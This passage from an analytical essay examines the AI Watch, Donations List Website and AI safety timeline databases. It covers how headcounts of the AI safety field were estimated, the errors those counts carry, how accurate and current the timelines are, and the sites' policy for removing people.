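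| Basis of the count | Technical safety (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three numbers (the cube root of their product), which gives about 312 technical FTEs and 107 in governance. He rounded the total of 419 to 400. Without AI Watch, the same method would have given about 480.

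The totals Hilton got from AI Watch and McAleese are almost identical, but probably by luck. AI Watch gave him nearly twice as many governance workers as McAleese did, and a quarter fewer technical ones. He had to use a lot of judgment in both cases.

Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, and he relied more heavily on AI Watch for this figure. He calculated the average ratio of researchers to staff at organizations where the site had enough data, then applied it to the whole field. The 90 percent interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the data hardly narrowed the estimate.

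This didn't matter much for Hilton's purpose, which was to find out whether the problem was neglected, because the field would have looked tiny even with an error of 100 people. He spent about two days on the estimate and thought that more work would not change anyone's decisions.

McAleese listed the earlier figure of 300 among past estimates but did not use AI Watch for his own count. He worked from organizations' staff pages, conversations with people who worked there, publications and LinkedIn, and arrived at 363 full-time researchers, which he rounded to 400.

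In November 2022 a reader of McAleese's post, jskatt, commented that AI Watch "seemed very bad". The site was missing five researchers, many of them mentors in a training program for the field, and four organizations: Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's figures, those four organizations had 26 researchers, only 7 percent of his total. But three of the four had started in 2021 or 2022, as had half of the technical groups whose founding years McAleese listed. By then Rice had little paid time for the site, and the directory fell behind as many new organizations entered the field.

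The same reader thought it strange that something as prominent as *What is effective altruism*, the official introduction to effective altruism, relied on the site. Benjamin Todd had cited AI Watch, among other sources, in a footnote, apparently for a headcount of 160 "notable researchers". The main text says only "a couple of hundred researchers". The reader asked where the 160 came from and got no answer in the thread.

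McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, raised his estimate to 1,100 FTEs, 600 of them technical. He used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organizations, then estimated the numbers from their websites. He doesn't mention AI Watch. When the old figure of 400 came up in a forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he referred readers to the new one.

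The newer count has some of the same faults. McAleese's table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. It lists 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the center's work was relevant. Another reader objected that McAleese was really counting people at AI safety organizations and so missed many academics. AI Watch can list individuals who belong to no organization, and it keeps people's past jobs, which a table of current totals leaves out.

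### How missing dates distort a headcount

Rice warns on AI Watch that he hasn't added many of the start and end dates for jobs, because they are hard to find. Employers announce new staff more often than departures, so end dates are probably harder to find. A job with no end date looks current, even if the person has left.

Suppose an organization always has 10 employees, each of whom stays for two years. After six years it has employed 30 people, and 20 of them have left. If contributors have found end dates for only half of the leavers, the other 10 still look like current staff, and the organization seems to employ 20 people instead of 10. After ten years it would seem to employ 30. The error grows as the organization ages.

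Some leavers also join another organization on the site, and anyone who adds up the staff of both will count them twice. Rice's search for people with two current jobs would not catch this, since it compares jobs only within one organization. Hilton mentioned the problem as a reason his estimate might be too high.

The missing organizations have the opposite effect, making the total too low. The two errors could cancel out in the total and still leave too many people counted at old organizations and too few at new ones. That would matter a lot in a study of how the field has changed, but little in an estimate of whether it has hundreds or thousands of members.

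Counts for past years are also uncertain because the database accepts only complete dates. A contributor who knows only that somebody left in 2021 has to pick a day, so that person could drop out of the count in January or stay in it until December.

Rice also acknowledges that the site's coverage was incomplete for individual researchers, former employees and interns, whom most organizations leave off their team pages. He wrote that the site covered the main AI safety organizations, but by late 2022 it no longer did.

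AI Watch lists a date for each organization's last major update, and its instructions for contributors include a search for organizations with job dates later than that. If an organization has many such jobs, somebody has usually added data and forgotten to change the update date. The search cannot find an organization that nobody has looked at for years.

### Who used the donations data

In August 2018, Rice posted a tutorial called *Donations List Website* on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked its readers whether they already used the site and what would make them use it more. He and Naik still considered the site unfinished and planned to launch it by the end of 2019.

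Rice gave examples of how he had used the site himself. He had used it to find names for AI Watch and Org Watch, and to see the donations of certain individuals, such as the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, in one place. He had also combined it with Org Watch to look for money that reached MIRI indirectly from the Open Philanthropy Project, a search that needed both databases. He looked first for organizations that had received Open Philanthropy money and had also donated to MIRI, and then for MIRI donors who worked at organizations that Open Philanthropy funded. He doesn't report how much he found, and a donation by an employee is a weak link, since people can spend their salaries as they like.

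The comments were few and mostly friendly. One reader had just used the site to trace the funding for their own work to its original source, so as to be open about it with people outside effective altruism, and had found no other source that traced it as well. Another found the site valuable, mainly for following Open Philanthropy, and had paid $645 for work on it, which matches Peter Hurford's total in the payment ledger. A commenter also complained that the site seemed "a huge amount of work" for an uncertain impact.

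When asked who the intended customer was, Rice pointed to people who had already collected similar data for themselves. One had analyzed Open Philanthropy's grants, and another had written a post on where some people donated in 2017. This was decent evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that such people would switch to somebody else's database. The main later example is evidence against this. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* took its figures from the funders' own grant databases and didn't mention Naik's site.

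Open Philanthropy gives money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which then makes its own grants, so McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund to avoid counting the same dollars twice. Naik's Donations List Website also lists some organizations as both donors and recipients, so adding up all its AI safety donations will give a total that is too high.

Other faults would make the figure too low. Rice admitted that he and Naik had assigned cause areas ad hoc and sometimes used different words for the same cause. The filter matches text, so a search for "AI safety" could miss a grant with another label. For the Gates Foundation, the site had only the grants that were easy to process by machine. The schedule for adding new grants was, in Rice's words, "somewhat arbitrary". The site let visitors check one kind of claim by comparing the donations that the charity evaluator GiveWell said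 it had influenced with those that Naik and Rice could trace.

### Readers of the AI safety timeline

In February 2021 Rice posted yearly highlights from the AI safety timeline to LessWrong and asked for corrections and for opinions on how useful the timeline was. One reader asked why it began in 2013, since they thought the earlier history was more interesting. Only the highlights began in 2013. The full timeline went back much further, and the reader was satisfied once somebody linked to it. The reader added that a similar timeline of near-term safety engineering would make a good part of a paper in progress very easy to write.

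That paper may never have cited the timeline. Searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up no paper that cites any of the three sites, although they can miss a reference in a footnote. An online bibliography on Stafforini's website includes Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* (2017). The timeline's list of outside mentions has one entry, a December 2017 tweet by Evan Sandhoefner, who used a screenshot to argue that progress was accelerating; the events up to 2002 filled only a fifth of the page.

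The sites' makers may have been their heaviest users. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* cites one filtered page of Open Philanthropy grants on the Donations List Website 29 times. This saved work, but a mistake in the donations data could carry over into the timeline.

The payment ledger has also had some reuse, with mixed results. Longterm Wiki's *Issa Rice* page puts Rice's monthly earnings at about $1,816 to $1,895 in "peak periods" in late 2016 and early 2017. Those are the figures for December 2016 and January 2017, but he earned $3,287 in December 2017. An automated check by the AI model Haiku 4.5 caught the error in April 2026. The error was easy to find because Naik publishes each month's payments separately.

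### How accurate and current the timelines are

The timeline of AI safety does well on basic facts. It gives the same founding years as McAleese's 2025 tables for MIRI (2000), the Future of Humanity Institute (2005), the Future of Life Institute (2014), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and Anthropic (2021). Where the two differ, the timeline's dates are better supported. McAleese dates OpenAI to 2016, but the timeline cites the company's announcement from December 11, 2015. For the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, McAleese gives 2012 and the timeline gives 2013. According to a news report cited in the timeline, the university announced the center in November 2012 and planned to launch it the following year.

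Another, more recent row dates the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to January 29, 2025, which is consistent with the report's date of January 2025. There are small errors, such as counting the European Union among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risks.

The choice of events is more open to question. For the years since 2000, Rice and Naik include commentary if it was fairly notable or changed the conversation in particular communities, and LessWrong is plainly one of those. Of the 11 rows for 2025, at least five are about something published or announced there. Only two are mainly about government work, and none is about the release of a new AI model. A reader would learn much more about what worried people in the AI safety community that spring than about what AI companies were releasing.

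As of May 2026, the last event on the page was from May 28, 2025. The yearly highlights stop at 2023, and the table of Google Scholar results dates from May 2021. Rice and Naik also list subjects they have yet to cover, including more work by technical researchers such as Abram Demski.

An earlier version had a notice at the top saying it offered focused coverage only until November 2022. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* had a similar notice in 2024, with a cutoff of November 2021. These notices are useful because a timeline with a few recent rows can look complete when it isn't.

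### Removing people from AI Watch

A wrong or outdated row in AI Watch can also affect the person it describes. Rice and Naik usually agree to remove information if the person has a good reason for wanting it out of public view and it isn't easy to find elsewhere, for example on LinkedIn or an employer's website. Information that the person is already having taken down elsewhere also qualifies. Their example of a good reason is someone moving into mental health work who doesn't want future clients to look up personal details. Requests go to Naik. The policy isn't binding, and he and Rice can refuse a request or change the rules without notice.

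There is a reasonable case for listing people without asking them. Most entries give a name, an employer and a job title, which the employer has often published already. If Rice needed permission, the site would leave out everyone who didn't reply, and an estimate like Hilton's would depend partly on who replied.

The case against listing people is stronger for old jobs and for people on the edge of the field. Somebody who wrote a couple of blog posts years ago never chose to appear in a directory of AI safety. Contributors also recover jobs from archived team pages. They enter people who have changed their names under the newest name, so a search for that name can bring up work done under the old one. Each fact may have been public, but few people would have put them together. Because the data is in the public domain, others can keep copies after Rice deletes a row.

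The second condition puts most of the work on the person who objects, because someone with a good reason to be removed from AI Watch must first deal with every other place where the information is easy to find. Rice could notify people when he adds them so that they can correct mistakes, without requiring their consent to be listed. But finding each person's address and writing to them might take almost as long as entering the data.
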